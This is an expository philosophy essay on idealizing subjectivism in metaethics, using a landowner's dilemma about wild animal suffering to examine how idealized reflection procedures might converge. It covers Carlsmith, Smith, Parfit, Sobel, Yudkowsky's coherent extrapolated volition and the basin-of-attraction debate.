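# Convergence in the limit and the choice of procedure in theories of idealized value

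## Idealized value and the choice of procedure

Idealizing subjectivism is a view in metaethics, the branch of philosophy that studies what value is and what makes claims about it true. It holds that something is valuable for a person because that person would value it after an ideal process of reflection, with more information, more time and better reasoning than anyone actually has. Idealizing subjectivists reject the moral realist claim that some things are good whatever anyone's attitudes are. They also deny that a person's present wants determine what is valuable for her. She can be wrong about that, even though nothing outside her own psychology makes her wrong.

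The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the view under this name in 2021. In his formulation, a thing X has intrinsic value relative to an agent A in exactly those cases where some idealization procedure would leave A with certain evaluative attitudes toward X, and it has that value because A would have those attitudes. These attitudes include judgments, desires, commitments and plans. "Relative to A" means that X gives reasons to act to A, but not necessarily to anyone else. An idealization procedure is any specified way of improving a person's information, reasoning or character, and its output is a set of these attitudes.

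In a theory of idealized value, the attitudes of idealized people must explain why something is valuable, not just indicate that it is. Suppose that well-informed people always came to value kindness, but only because they noticed that it was good independently of their attitudes. Their attitudes would then only be a reliable sign of value, which a realist could accept. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, draws the same distinction for theories of well-being. For a subjectivist, the right sort of desire grounds a person's good and does not merely track it.

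In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral terms through the reactions of an ideal observer, an imagined being who knows and vividly perceives every non-ethical fact. Kawall calls this perhaps the best-known explicit defence of such a theory. Richard Brandt replaced Firth's impersonal observer with an idealized version of the individual. *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman 1988) explains that Brandt took "good" to mean what a person would desire after "cognitive psychotherapy", in which she repeatedly and vividly pictures the available facts that bear on her desires. Peter Railton then made the idealized self something like an adviser. For him, a person's good is what he would want himself to want if he considered his actual situation fully informed and free of errors in reasoning. In the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989), Michael Smith described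 the whole family as theories that analyse value as a disposition to take a favourable attitude under suitable conditions. David Lewis's own version, which he reprinted as *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), says that a thing is a value just in case we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. Lewis lists five questions that this definition raises, including which conditions are ideal, a question that turns out to be very hard.

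### Why idealize at all

In one of Carlsmith's cases, Alfred wants his new puppy, Doggo, to be happy. But Doggo is a simple robot with no consciousness, built by mischievous aliens. When Alfred gives up an evening to take Doggo to the park, he achieves nothing he cares about. If he knew the facts, he would stop caring about Doggo in this way, so he seems to be making a mistake by his own standards.

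Another case involves no false belief about the world. Giovanni thinks it wrong to let a child drown in order to save an expensive suit. He also thinks it permissible to buy a suit when the same money would save a child far away, and he sees no moral difference between the two situations. He cannot consistently hold all three convictions. If he had to give one up, it would be the claim that the situations are alike.

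These two cases need different remedies. Alfred already wants conscious creatures to be happy, so one fact is enough to correct him. Giovanni has to decide which of his convictions to give up, and no further fact about suits or children settles that. Carlsmith lists eight cases of this general kind and counts only Alfred's as a straightforward mistake about means. Most of the help people want from idealization is the kind Giovanni needs.

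David Enoch argued in 2005 that a subjectivist has no good reason to idealize. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he compares desires to a watch. People maintain a watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be right and nobody would have a reason to maintain the watch. Likewise, if desires make things valuable, there seems to be no reason to improve them. Sobel replies that a person may have a poor idea of what the option she desires would be like. He compares idealization to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, vary the order, and make sure that she is about equally hungry each time. They can do this with no view about which flavour ought to win.

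That answer gives subjectivists a good reason to supply information and experience without first assuming an independent truth about value. But it helps little with Giovanni, who may know perfectly well what both of his situations are like, or with a taster who has tried two flavours properly and still likes each in its own way.

### The problem of choosing a procedure

The running example is Ines, who owns a wild valley. She cares about reducing suffering, and most of the young animals in the valley starve or die of parasites within weeks. She also cares about wild nature, meaning land that nobody manages. She could pay for a programme of medicine and birth control for the animals, but that would make the valley more like a farm. Let *w* be the weight, between 0 and 1, that she should give to reducing suffering when it conflicts with leaving nature wild. If *w* is above 0.5, she starts the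 programme, and if it is below 0.5, she leaves the valley alone.

If idealizing subjectivism is true, the right *w* for Ines is the one she would arrive at after idealization. She can think of several ways to idealize. She could reflect alone for as long as she liked, debate the matter with copies of herself, or set up an assembly in which delegates speak for each of her conflicting views and then vote.

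Some procedures are clearly unacceptable. A blow to the head or brainwashing could give Ines almost any values. A realist would rule these out because they lead people away from the truth about value. An idealizing subjectivist cannot give that reason, because on her view there is no truth about value for Ines until some procedure has produced one. The subjectivist needs another way to decide which procedures count.

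Full information is the obvious candidate because it rules out any later discovery that could undermine Ines's choice, but it may not settle what she wants. She could know the parasite load of every fox in the valley and exactly what it is like to be each of them, and still want both things. An old point of David Hume's applies here. If a person cannot learn what to want for its own sake from some of the facts, it is hard to see how they could learn it from all of them. It is also unclear what counts as informing someone. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. Full information seems to require an altruist to read it, even if he learns beforehand that it would convert him too. He might well consider that brainwashing, although he would call it an insight after reading the book.

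The order of learning may also matter. If Ines reads the ecologists before she watches the fox cubs starve, she may reach a different verdict than if she had watched the cubs first, even though she ends up knowing the same things. This is path dependence, meaning that the final verdict depends on the order or accidents of reflection.

On a more promising view, full information is only the starting point, and the main task is to make Ines's views fit together. Philosophers call the result reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches when she has adjusted her judgments about cases and her general principles until they fit each other. Giovanni, for example, holds two judgments about cases and one general claim that do not fit together, so he must revise at least one of them. But this description leaves open how much to adjust the judgments and how much to adjust the principles. Should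 Ines give up a firm judgment about the valley because a simple principle contradicts it, or should she complicate the principle? The good record of simple theories in physics and statistics is not a reason to favor simplicity here, because that record consists in getting independent truths right, and here there are none.

The assembly has the same problem, since its answer can change with the procedure even when the facts about the valley do not. Suppose Ines seats five fully informed delegates, three of whom favour *w* = 0.3 and two of whom favour *w* = 0.9. If the assembly decides by majority, the answer is 0.3 and the valley stays wild. If it takes the average, the answer is 0.54 and the programme goes ahead.

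Lukas Gloor's essay *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* shows how many such decisions there are. Gloor divides a reflection procedure into an environment (the options open to the person) and a strategy (how she uses them), and both require judgment from the start. Loneliness and boredom may skew Ines's conclusions if she spends years thinking alone, as may sympathy for the values of people she loves if she brings them in. She also has to decide whether to alter her own mind, and whether she would still trust the person she became. Even removing everyday pressure matters, because if the world stands still while she reflects, she may lose the urgency that gave her values their force. If different runs of the reflection led her to hold different values with confidence, Gloor would say that her values were under-defined. The more common term is indeterminacy, which means that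 there is no fact about which of several verdicts is correct.

Since the facts do not settle which procedure is right, perhaps the right one is whichever Ines actually favours. But she may be as torn about procedures as she is about the valley. On some days she trusts solitary thought, and on others she suspects that alone she merely talks herself into things. Telling her to use the procedure she favours would then not help her choose, just as telling a club that cannot agree on a voting rule to vote under the best rule would not help it decide.

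Suppose, though, that she clearly favours the assembly, then learns that it would lead her to give up wild nature entirely. She might accept that, or she might conclude that something is wrong with the assembly, which seems a sensible way to reason. She can't reason that way if her present attitudes fix the procedure once and for all, because she would then judge all her other views by her views about method and have no way to judge those. It isn't obvious why her preferences about how to reflect should have this priority over her other preferences.

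Defining the right procedure as the one she would favour if she were idealized is circular, because idealizing her already requires choosing a procedure. A self-endorsing procedure, one whose output includes approval of that same procedure, would satisfy the definition, but brainwashing can produce that kind of approval too.

Mixing actual and idealized attitudes does not obviously help. Carlsmith tries out a definition on which a person's values are whatever ten copies of that person would want after a thousand years of thought. The copies may take no step that another ten copies would reject after thinking about it for a thousand years. It is unclear why the numbers should not be larger, or who checks the second group. Someone with limited resources can reasonably stop somewhere, but this procedure is supposed to *constitute* what is valuable, and any stopping point looks like one that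 a more thorough procedure might overturn.

### The hope for convergence

A natural reply is that, past some point, more resources and more checking might no longer change the conclusion. It would then not matter whether the definition specified a thousand years or a billion, as long as that was enough. A wide range of procedures, each taken that far, might also reach roughly the same conclusion, and then it would not much matter which one the definition named. Carlsmith raises this possibility without relying on it, and he concludes that people must in the end do some of the choosing themselves.

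The reply needs both steps. If Ines's solitary reflection led to one stable answer and her assembly led to a different stable answer, she would still have to choose between them.

For a fixed evaluative question, let V(P, n) be the verdict of procedure P after n stages. A stage is any unit of further reflection, such as another year of thought or another sitting of the assembly. The verdict may be yes or no, or a number like Ines's *w*.

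The verdict of P *settles* if there is some stage N after which it never changes, that is, V(P, n) = V(P, N) for every n ≥ N. Ines may change her mind any number of times before N, and the definition does not require that she be able to tell when N has passed.

A numerical verdict *converges* on a value L if, for every margin ε > 0, there is a stage N such that |V(P, n) − L| < ε for every n ≥ N. That is, the verdict eventually stays within any chosen margin of L. Every numerical verdict that settles also converges, but a verdict can converge without settling. If Ines's weight after n stages is 0.6 + 0.1/n, it runs 0.7, 0.65, 0.633 and so on, getting closer to 0.6 at every stage without reaching it. This is harmless, since she should start the programme at every one of those weights.

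It isn't always harmless. Suppose her weight at stage n is 0.5 + (−1)ⁿ/(10n). The sequence begins 0.4, 0.55, 0.467, 0.525 and converges on 0.5, but her practical verdict never settles. She decides to leave the valley alone whenever the weight is below 0.5 and to start the programme whenever it is above, so her decision flips at every stage. Anyone who claims that reflection converges therefore has to specify what converges.

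*Agreement across procedures* concerns a candidate class C of procedures. The class agrees if there is a single verdict v on which every procedure P in C converges. (For a yes-or-no question, converging just means settling.) Agreement requires more than each procedure converging on some verdict. If solitary reflection takes Ines to 0.7, debate to 0.55 and the assembly to 0.3, each procedure converges on a verdict, but the class does not agree.

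As people usually state it, the hope is only that the procedures in C reach *roughly* the same conclusion. This means that, for some tolerance δ, each procedure has a limit and no two limits differ by more than δ. How small δ must be depends on the question. With δ = 0.05, procedures that end at 0.62 and 0.66 count as agreeing, and they are close enough for Ines's purposes. Procedures that end at 0.48 and 0.52 also count as agreeing, although one leaves the valley wild and the other does not.

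So far, reflection has varied only in its number of stages. The procedure P and the level of ratification can also vary. Ratification is the approval of a procedure, or of a step in it, through a further process of reflection. At level zero, Ines simply thinks. At level one, a step in her thinking counts only if a further process of reflection leads to its approval. At level two, that approval must itself be approved, which is meta-ratification, and so on. Adding stages at the same level, adding levels over the same stages, and switching to a different procedure are separate changes, and a verdict that stays the same under one may differ under another.

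Suppose that Ines reflects alone for forty years and settles on *w* = 0.7, which she would never revise however long she continued. A panel of her copies then reviews the record. They object to a step in the twelfth year, when she stopped caring about wildness after a week spent watching fox cubs starve. Without that step, the same forty years of thought lead to 0.4. More time would never have exposed the problem, because she had stopped looking for one. Even if 0.4 survived every further level of checking, it might be the answer only of Ines reflecting alone, and an assembly of her views, given as much time and checking, might keep voting for the programme.

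## The view that rational reflection leads everyone to the same reasons

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things. This claim is much stronger than the hope that Ines's solitary reflection and her assembly would agree about the valley. If Smith is right, every sound procedure would lead her to the same conclusions as everyone else, and she would not need to worry about which one to use.

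### Smith's argument

Smith begins by distinguishing two kinds of reason. A motivating reason is the desire and the belief about means that together explain why someone acted. A normative reason justifies the action. A man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin has a motivating reason to drink it but no normative reason.

Normative reasons depend on what is desirable, which Smith defines through an idealized self. In *Internal Reasons* (2009, first published in 1995), he holds that an act is desirable for someone in certain circumstances if she would want to do it in those circumstances were she fully rational. He takes this to be part of what "desirable" means. In a review of the article, Overton (1996) explains why the rational self must be an adviser and not an example to copy. A calm person may be able to do things in a tense situation that a nervous person cannot, so the nervous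 person should ask what her calmer self would want *her* to do.

Smith takes his account of full rationality largely from Bernard Williams. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. Williams took correct deliberation to be mainly means-end reasoning and the use of imagination. Smith adds systematic justification, which is reflective equilibrium applied to desires. A person looks over her specific desires and asks whether some more general desire would unify and justify them. If it would, the enlarged set is rationally better, so she has reason to acquire the general desire and perhaps to drop specific ones that no longer fit. Hubin's critique of Smith, *Converging on values* (1999), describes a case where this works well. Two people want their friends to flourish and have no such desire about strangers. Neither can find a difference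 between friends and strangers that she is willing to call relevant, so both come to want everyone to flourish.

So reasoning can change what people want for its own sake, but this doesn't show that it would change everyone's desires in the same direction. For that, Smith turns to the concept of a reason. When Ines says that there is reason to start the programme and her neighbour denies it, they seem to be disagreeing about one thing. If each woman used "reason" to mean "what I would rationally want", both could be right and they would not be disagreeing. Smith also thinks that relative reasons would be arbitrary, because they would depend on whatever desires a person happened to start with. He concludes that normative reasons exist only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires.

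"All" means all possible agents. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, imagines a world where everyone wants only for there to be as much pleasure as possible. Those people agree, but people in another world might agree on something else, so their agreement would be an accident.

This conceptual claim could be true even if nothing satisfied it, in which case there would be no normative reasons. Smith therefore needs grounds for expecting convergence. One is that a person who believes something is desirable but doesn't desire it is incoherent, so an argument that changes her belief should change her desire too. As people hear better arguments, they should give up claims that no argument supports. The other ground is that past moral disputes that once looked as stuck as today's ended partly through argument. Smith thinks the best explanation is that people were converging on a priori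 moral truths, which are far from obvious but can be known by reflection alone.

The blog post *Convergence ethics and a priori* (2005) compares desires with a priori beliefs. Smith suggests that an a priori belief is true because everyone would accept it after making their beliefs as informed, coherent and unified as possible. The post argues that we have just as much reason to expect convergence among coherent desires as among coherent a priori beliefs. That should trouble anyone who accepts Smith's account of a priori truth but rejects his account of value. But we expect mathematicians to converge in good part because they have a long record of agreeing on whether a proof works.

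### Parfit's Convergence Claim

Derek Parfit also hoped for agreement, but within a very different theory. In *On What Matters* (2011) he defended what he called Objectivism, and, as Smith notes in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, he argued against every form of Subjectivism. He held that some things give people reasons regardless of what they want, and that people can recognize such truths by thinking about them. Persistent disagreement would threaten this view, because if careful, well-informed people kept arriving at opposite beliefs, none of them would have much ground for trusting their own.

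In his Convergence Claim, Parfit predicted that nearly everyone would have sufficiently similar normative beliefs under ideal conditions. In these conditions, everyone would know all the relevant non-normative facts, use the same normative concepts, understand and carefully reflect on the relevant arguments, and be free from distorting influences. The claim is about beliefs, whereas Smith's is about desires, and it allows for a few dissenters and some differences of detail.

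Parfit used the conditions to explain apparent counterexamples. Rich people who think they owe little to the poor may be letting self-interest distort their judgment. Other disagreements are about borderline cases, or about comparisons too imprecise to have an exact answer. Nietzsche was a harder case because he sometimes praised suffering, and Parfit thought almost anyone would accept on reflection that suffering is bad. Parfit argued that distorting influences explain part of what Nietzsche wrote, and that Nietzsche often understood morality as a set of commands and so was not always using Parfit's concept of a reason.

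Each of these explanations is plausible on its own. But unless there is a way to identify a distorting influence without first looking at the verdict it produced, defenders of the claim could explain away any disagreement, and none could ever count against it.

### Sobel's challenge

In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, David Sobel (1999) attacks both halves of Smith's case. He first distinguishes two kinds of convergence. In the first, everyone agrees about what each person has reason to do, for example that a lover of chocolate ice cream has reason to choose chocolate. Followers of Hume, who think that a person's reasons depend on her own desires, can accept this. Smith needs the second kind, in which rational agents want the same kinds of thing for themselves. This is much harder to believe, since we don't expect reason to lead everyone to prefer chocolate.

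Smith answers by treating tastes as part of a person's circumstances. A beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to a good wine bar if he preferred wine. He and the wine drinker then share a conditional desire, even though they order different drinks. Sobel counts this as a virtue of Smith's theory.

Agreeing that people should indulge their tastes for as long as they have them doesn't settle what to do about ideals. Sobel borrows a contrast from Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he came to like it. Gibbard also opposed cruelty, but he wanted not to be cruel even if he came to want to be. So full convergence would require rational agents to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes, and then to share all their ideals, including personal ones that nobody thinks binding on others, such as always dressing well. If Ines's love of wild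 nature is a taste, her neighbour can agree that Ines should indulge it as long as she has it. But Ines may want the valley left alone even if she stops caring about it. Full convergence would then require every rational being to come to share her ideal, or Ines to lose it.

The phrase "the same desires" is also ambiguous. In *Convergence and the Agent's Point of View* (2024), Nathan Howard points out that two runners who both want to win want incompatible events. If convergence means wanting the same events, rational agents might all want one particular runner to win. But Smith accepts that a parent can have a special reason to save her own child instead of two strangers, and it is difficult to see how she could have that reason if everyone wanted the same events.

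Sobel then disputes the claim that reasons require convergence. Ines and her neighbour can argue about whether Ines has reason to start the programme even if only Ines's desires bear on the answer. They would be arguing about what she would want after deliberating properly, much as they might argue about what red wine does to her body. A preference for chocolate is arbitrary in Smith's sense, yet it still seems a perfectly good reason to choose chocolate. Sobel also points out that if reasons require full convergence and rational agents fail to converge, nobody has any reason to avoid pain. He finds that hard to take seriously, and the objection is strong. Smith could retreat to the claim that each reason requires agreement only on the matter it concerns, but a person would still have no reason to choose the flavour she likes if rational agents disagreed about ice cream.

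Sobel grants that people have often come to agree about morality, but he says that in many cases the arguments were bad, the people who might have objected could not, or the two sides already shared a moral vocabulary and upbringing. Smith needs cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Surveys of professional philosophers could not supply such cases, since most philosophers have had similar training. Smith had also endorsed Parfit's earlier remark that religious belief long prevented moral reasoning from developing freely. If Parfit was right, much of the agreement reached in those centuries is poor evidence about where free reasoning leads.

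### What Smith gave up

Thirty years after the book, Smith gave up much of this view. He does not mention Sobel, and credits the decisive objection to Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. He presents it through two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent reasoners, and each considers the other's premises and finds satisfying grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants to maximize welfare, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who thinks morality rests on principles people could justify to one another.

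If either is failing to reason ideally, it must be because some of his premises lack rational credibility. Smith cannot define credible premises as those that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because on his theory what is desirable depends on where ideal reasoners end up, and he has not yet established who they are. In the book he tried to exclude people guilty of group-think or intellectual arrogance. He now says that he never showed how to identify those faults without assuming the right answer, and he calls his attempt to vindicate desirability "a failure".

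He also withdraws the demand that every reason be non-arbitrary. Smith now thinks it is right that different ideal agents may live in very different ways because they happen to want different things. This concedes most of Sobel's point about ice cream. Smith still thinks that *moral* reasons hold for every possible agent, but he has a new argument for this.

### Whether coherence can remove a repugnant aim

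The daleks, the villains of the British television series *Doctor Who*, want to conquer new territory and exterminate everyone who is not a dalek. Lenman (1999), in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, points out that they pursue these ends with great ingenuity and are excellent logicians. Calling them irrational seems to misdescribe what is wrong with them. Smith replies in *The Non-arbitrariness of Reasons* (1999) that Lenman's criticisms miss their target and that the anti-rationalism behind them is implausible.

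Hubin imagines one person who wants others to flourish for its own sake and another who wants them to suffer and die for its own sake. Hubin sees no reason to think that correcting their beliefs and unifying their desires would make them converge. Actual people who want others to suffer may have other desires that would draw them away from this one, but that would be a lucky fact about human nature, and Smith needs convergence among all possible rational agents.

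Coherence alone cannot guarantee that rational agents converge on the same desires. Suppose agent A has one basic desire, that others flourish, and ranks every outcome by how much flourishing it contains. Agent B has the reverse ranking, preferring *x* to *y* exactly when A prefers *y* to *x*. If A's preferences contain no cycles, neither do B's. If a function *u* represents A's preferences, including preferences between gambles, then −*u* represents B's. B also has a single general desire that explains all the specific ones. Any measure of coherence that depends only on how desires fit together must therefore give A and B the same score. More information won't separate them either, since B knows exactly what suffering is like and wants it anyway. Vividly imagining suffering might awaken sympathy in some agents, but it pleases B.

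A rationalist can reply that wanting others to suffer is irrational in itself. Then B is not fully rational, but this conclusion does not rest on coherence. As Lenman says, if rationality requires little more than consistency, it is unlikely to yield morality, and if it requires much more, the definition of rationality may already include morality. Gilbert Harman's successful criminal, who sees no reason to care about his victims, raises the same problem. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's answer to this case is inadequate, because his view requires every fully rational agent to want the same thing, and a single sensible agent who wants something else would refute it.

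Coherence can also leave a single person with more than one answer. Hubin thinks it almost certain that some sets of desires could develop, without rational error, into either of two equally unified sets. Two people who begin with a mild disagreement about income tax might even move further apart, one towards radical equality and the other towards laissez-faire, as each works out the general desire behind the specific one. Ines might be able to organize the rest of her desires around either her wish to relieve suffering or her wish to leave nature alone.

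Smith's newer argument does not rely on coherence to produce agreement. An agent is a being that acts on its desires and its beliefs about means, and some agents are better at being agents than others, just as some parasites are better at being parasites. An ideal agent reliably does what it has most reason to do, and would do so in other circumstances too. Its own later desires or other agents may get in the way. Smith argues that ideal agents are more secure if all of them want every agent to have the capacity to gain knowledge and satisfy desires, and want not to interfere when others use it. He calls these the desires to help and not to interfere, and thinks having them is part of being an ideal agent. If he is right, the dalek is defective as an agent even if it is coherent.

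This is a better answer to the daleks than the appeal to coherence, but it has a weak point. A dalek is protected by others' desire to leave it alone, so one that already dominates its neighbours gains little from wanting to leave them alone in return. Smith replies that its dominance could easily have failed, and that we should prefer the theory of reasons on which ideal agents succeed more robustly. The dalek's defender can accept the first point and still ask why robustness across a whole community should determine what this dalek has reason to do.

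### Whether agreement explains value

Even if every sound procedure reached the same verdict, the agreement could have different explanations. Twenty thermometers in a room may all read 18 degrees because the room is at 18 degrees. Twenty votes for a candidate make her the winner, and there was no winner to detect before the vote. If idealized people agree as the thermometers do, because they detect something that was already there, then idealizing subjectivism is false despite the convergence.

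Parfit's view is of the thermometer kind. Smith's is harder to place. He wrote that the best explanation of moral agreement is convergence on a priori moral truths, which fits the thermometer model, but on his theory those truths are about what rational agents would converge on. Suppose that all ideal reasoners ask which *w* ideal reasoners would settle on for Ines. Whether they all settle on 0.3 or 0.9, their answer will be correct. To choose between the two, they must consider something else, such as what the foxes go through, and that consideration then seems to justify the answer.

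Something other than reason itself or a truth about value might also explain agreement. People may converge because they share a human nature or, as Hubin suggests, because they are inclined to seek consensus. Procedures might converge because they correct their own errors, even without an independent truth to find.

David Enoch's "Why Idealize?" (2005) gives the realist an advantage here. His comparison with the watch assumed that the natural reason to care about good conditions is accuracy. We trust a witness who stood close by and had good eyesight because those conditions make her more likely to be right about what happened. A realist can explain in the same way why calm, information and careful thought matter in ethics, but a subjectivist cannot. Enoch worries that idealization then looks ad hoc, as if the subjectivist includes it only because actual desires give embarrassing results.

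Sobel's ice cream test is one reply, and Alfred's mistake about Doggo suggests another, since correcting it serves a concern he already has. Smith's theory suggests a third, which is that incoherence can be a fault without being an inaccuracy. For example, someone who prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles and Los Angeles to New York has gone wrong somehow, even if no independent truth ranks the three cities.

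These replies justify some idealization but give little reason to expect convergence. Sobel's tasters may keep liking different flavours, people start with different concerns, and A and B are both perfectly coherent. Convergence would be best supported by the explanation that everyone is detecting the same thing, which a subjectivist cannot accept.

Convergence might also be unwelcome. If all starting points lead to one set of values, some people must end up with values very different from those they began with, and Lenman observes that we might be those people. If we argued with the daleks and lost, he thinks we would say "so much the worse for the categorical requirements of reason", which suggests that the authority of our values never came from those requirements. A realist may answer that people can be badly mistaken and should hope to find out when they are. Smith cannot give that answer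 as easily, because he set out to explain why the demands of reason matter to us.

### What the view predicts

Let V(P, *s*) be the verdict that procedure P converges on when it starts from the desires *s*. Smith's original view implies that, for any question about ideals rather than mere tastes, V(P, *s*) is the same for every sound P and every possible *s*. Solitary reflection and the assembly must therefore both lead Ines from her own starting desires to the same *w*. Either procedure must also lead her neighbour, and a being that loathes both foxes and forests, to that *w*.

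On Parfit's looser prediction, nearly everyone who met his conditions would agree that the suffering in the valley is bad. They might still disagree about how much it matters compared with wildness, because that comparison may be imprecise.

On Smith's present view, every ideal agent wants to help and not to interfere. He counts kangaroos and sharks as agents, so Ines's foxes presumably qualify. Medicine would help them, but birth control might interfere. Smith admits that his argument leaves the weights of these reasons "extremely vague", and he expects people to settle them in part by agreeing on social rules. He therefore predicts that every sound procedure will retain some concern for the foxes, but he does not predict a single value of *w*.

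A lasting conflict between two of Ines's own sound procedures would refute the original prediction, even without a comparison with the neighbour. But if all of Ines's procedures agreed, that would not show that anyone else's would agree with them, since Ines's procedures all began with Ines's desires.

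## The view that self-correction brings procedures together without an independent truth

All of Ines's procedures begin with Ines's desires. That is a weakness in an argument that everyone has the same reasons, but it helps anyone who only hopes that Ines's own procedures will agree. They can drop Smith's claim about all possible agents and still argue that solitary reflection, debate and the assembly will end near the same *w*, even if there is no independent truth about the valley.

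Her argument has three steps. First, all sensible procedures correct certain faults. If Ines believes that foxes feel no pain, has contradictory convictions, or makes up her mind in an afternoon, a year alone and a year of debate should both correct that. Second, people who follow a procedure can find and repair faults in the procedure itself. If the loudest delegate wins every vote in the assembly, the others can change the rules. Third, the procedures all start from one mind, so they have far less disagreement to remove than if they had to reconcile Ines with a dalek.

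Proponents of this view hope that different procedures for reflection will correct themselves until they reach the same values, even without an independent truth to guide them, much as rain falling on opposite slopes of a valley ends up in the same river.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that an extremely powerful artificial intelligence follow a procedure under which it acts only where people's idealized wishes agree. He thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover, so he did not rely on one.

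In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *volition* is for B, since he would choose B if he knew where the diamond was. Extrapolating someone's volition means working out what she would want after changes such as learning a relevant fact.

Yudkowsky imagines humanity as it would be if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The wish to be a better person matters in the case of Fred, who wants to kill Steve. Fred tells himself that Steve is a danger to others, but in fact he hates him. He also believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody, a wish that would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his earlier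 self, so Yudkowsky does not count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation also has people grow up together because nobody forms her values alone. People's wishes also apply to the method itself, which leaves out any desire that a person would not want it to include and can rewrite or replace itself.

Yudkowsky uses three quantities, which he admits are ad hoc, to describe how such an extrapolation can go wrong. *Spread* is high when the extrapolation gives no single predictable answer. If accidents of reflection give Ines a 70 per cent chance of ending at 0.7 and a 30 per cent chance of ending at 0.3, her volition about the valley has a lot of spread. Path dependence is one cause of spread. *Muddle* is inconsistency, as when she would resent the programme if it went ahead and resent its absence if it did not. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to her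 as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, she would first need long education and argument, and at a long one she would find the result incomprehensible.

People's volitions *cohere* when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle, and no strong disagreement counters them. A strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of people might therefore outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Preventing something also takes less agreement than bringing it about. If people's unimaginably distant future selves would probably place a huge value on cheesecake, that may be no reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake now, but it is probably a reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Yudkowsky doubted these rules even before he published them, because requiring broad agreement could make a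 poor starting procedure hard to replace. But he kept the idea that the procedure should leave options open where extrapolations diverge, and he accepted that humanity might want nothing coherent at all. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary, describes how limited the agreement might be, with nearly everyone wanting not to be turned into paperclips but still disagreeing about other things.

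The agreement here is between people, but Ines could apply the same rule to her procedures and start the programme only if solitary reflection, debate and the assembly all favoured it.

Yudkowsky has reasons to expect some coherence. People disagree partly because they hold different factual beliefs, reason badly, or act on impulses they would rather not have, and extrapolation would reduce all of these. He also thinks that hatred tends to cancel out, because hostile groups want incompatible things. Gandhi and Martin Luther King both wished everyone well, so their wishes add up. This explains how goodwill could win when people's wishes are combined, provided that enough people already have it. It doesn't create goodwill in people who lack it, and Yudkowsky takes seriously the possibility that only a fifth of humanity would turn out to care about being kind. Nor does it help Ines, whose two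 aims don't come from hatred.

Yudkowsky also has a reply to the circularity of defining the right procedure as the one an idealized Ines would favour. She can't find out what wisdom is by asking what she would call wisdom if she were wiser. But she can ask what definition of wisdom she would choose if she knew more and thought faster, then ask what definition that wiser self would choose, and repeat this until the definition stops changing. This avoids the circle, but it doesn't guarantee that the definition will stop changing or that there is only one place for it to stop. Theorems about higher-order checking bear on whether it will stop. Yudkowsky allows that different starting definitions might lead to different self-consistent endpoints, and says he would accept any of them that gave people a good world to live in. That is sensible for someone who wants a good outcome, but less useful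 to a theory on which the endpoint defines what is valuable, because such a theory has no prior standard by which several endpoints could all be good.

If one definition of what people want produces no agreement, Yudkowsky permits trying only a few others. His example varies how far to extrapolate and allows two orders of evaluation. He is right to be strict, because someone who could try hundreds of definitions would probably find one that produced agreement, and that agreement would reflect her search more than anyone's values.

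More reflection might make agreement harder. In the discussion of *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, one commenter argues that the wish to be a better person draws on people's most abstract ideals, which vary more from person to person than their choices under everyday constraints. Yudkowsky accepts that this wish can increase spread as well as reduce it. Someone torn between two cities might predictably choose a third if she were nicer, but someone unsure what kind of person to become may also be unsure about millions of later decisions.

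### A basin of attraction

A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a changing system ends up in the same resting state. A ball released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, so the whole inside of the bowl is the basin. In *A broad basin of attraction around human values?*, Wei Dai asks whether reflection has a wide basin, so that people who start with distorted values would still reach the right ones.

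Wei Dai took the image from Paul Christiano, who had used it for AI systems that accept correction. Even a system with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can tell that the overseer would like it to have a better one. People might improve their grasp of their own values in the same way, if they wanted to. But Wei Dai points out that they may be uninterested in arguments against their moral beliefs, admire certainty more than doubt, or pick advisers who agree with them. These faults are worse than giving too much weight to a current ideology, because they keep a person from correcting her other faults.

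Abram Demski replied that there probably is a broad basin for people who are careful enough, though it may be very wide in some directions and very narrow in others. He imagines someone who looks for mistakes in her reasoning using her best current idea of what a mistake is. If she starts close enough to a good idea, she may remove mistakes faster than she makes new ones. Demski thinks it is harder to be wrong about broad principles of thinking than about particular values, partly because people can see which principles are useful in practice. This is a good point about principles for forming beliefs, but it is less reassuring about values, since what counts as useful depends on what someone is trying to achieve.

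Even very effective self-correction does not guarantee agreement across procedures. Suppose that solitary reflection has brought Ines to 0.8 and the assembly has brought her to 0.2, and that each further round halves the distance to a resting point. If both procedures have their resting point at 0.6, they nearly agree after five rounds, at about 0.606 and 0.588. If they are in different basins, with resting points at 0.7 and 0.3, each corrects itself just as quickly, but after five rounds they are at about 0.703 and 0.297, and they will never be less than 0.4 apart.

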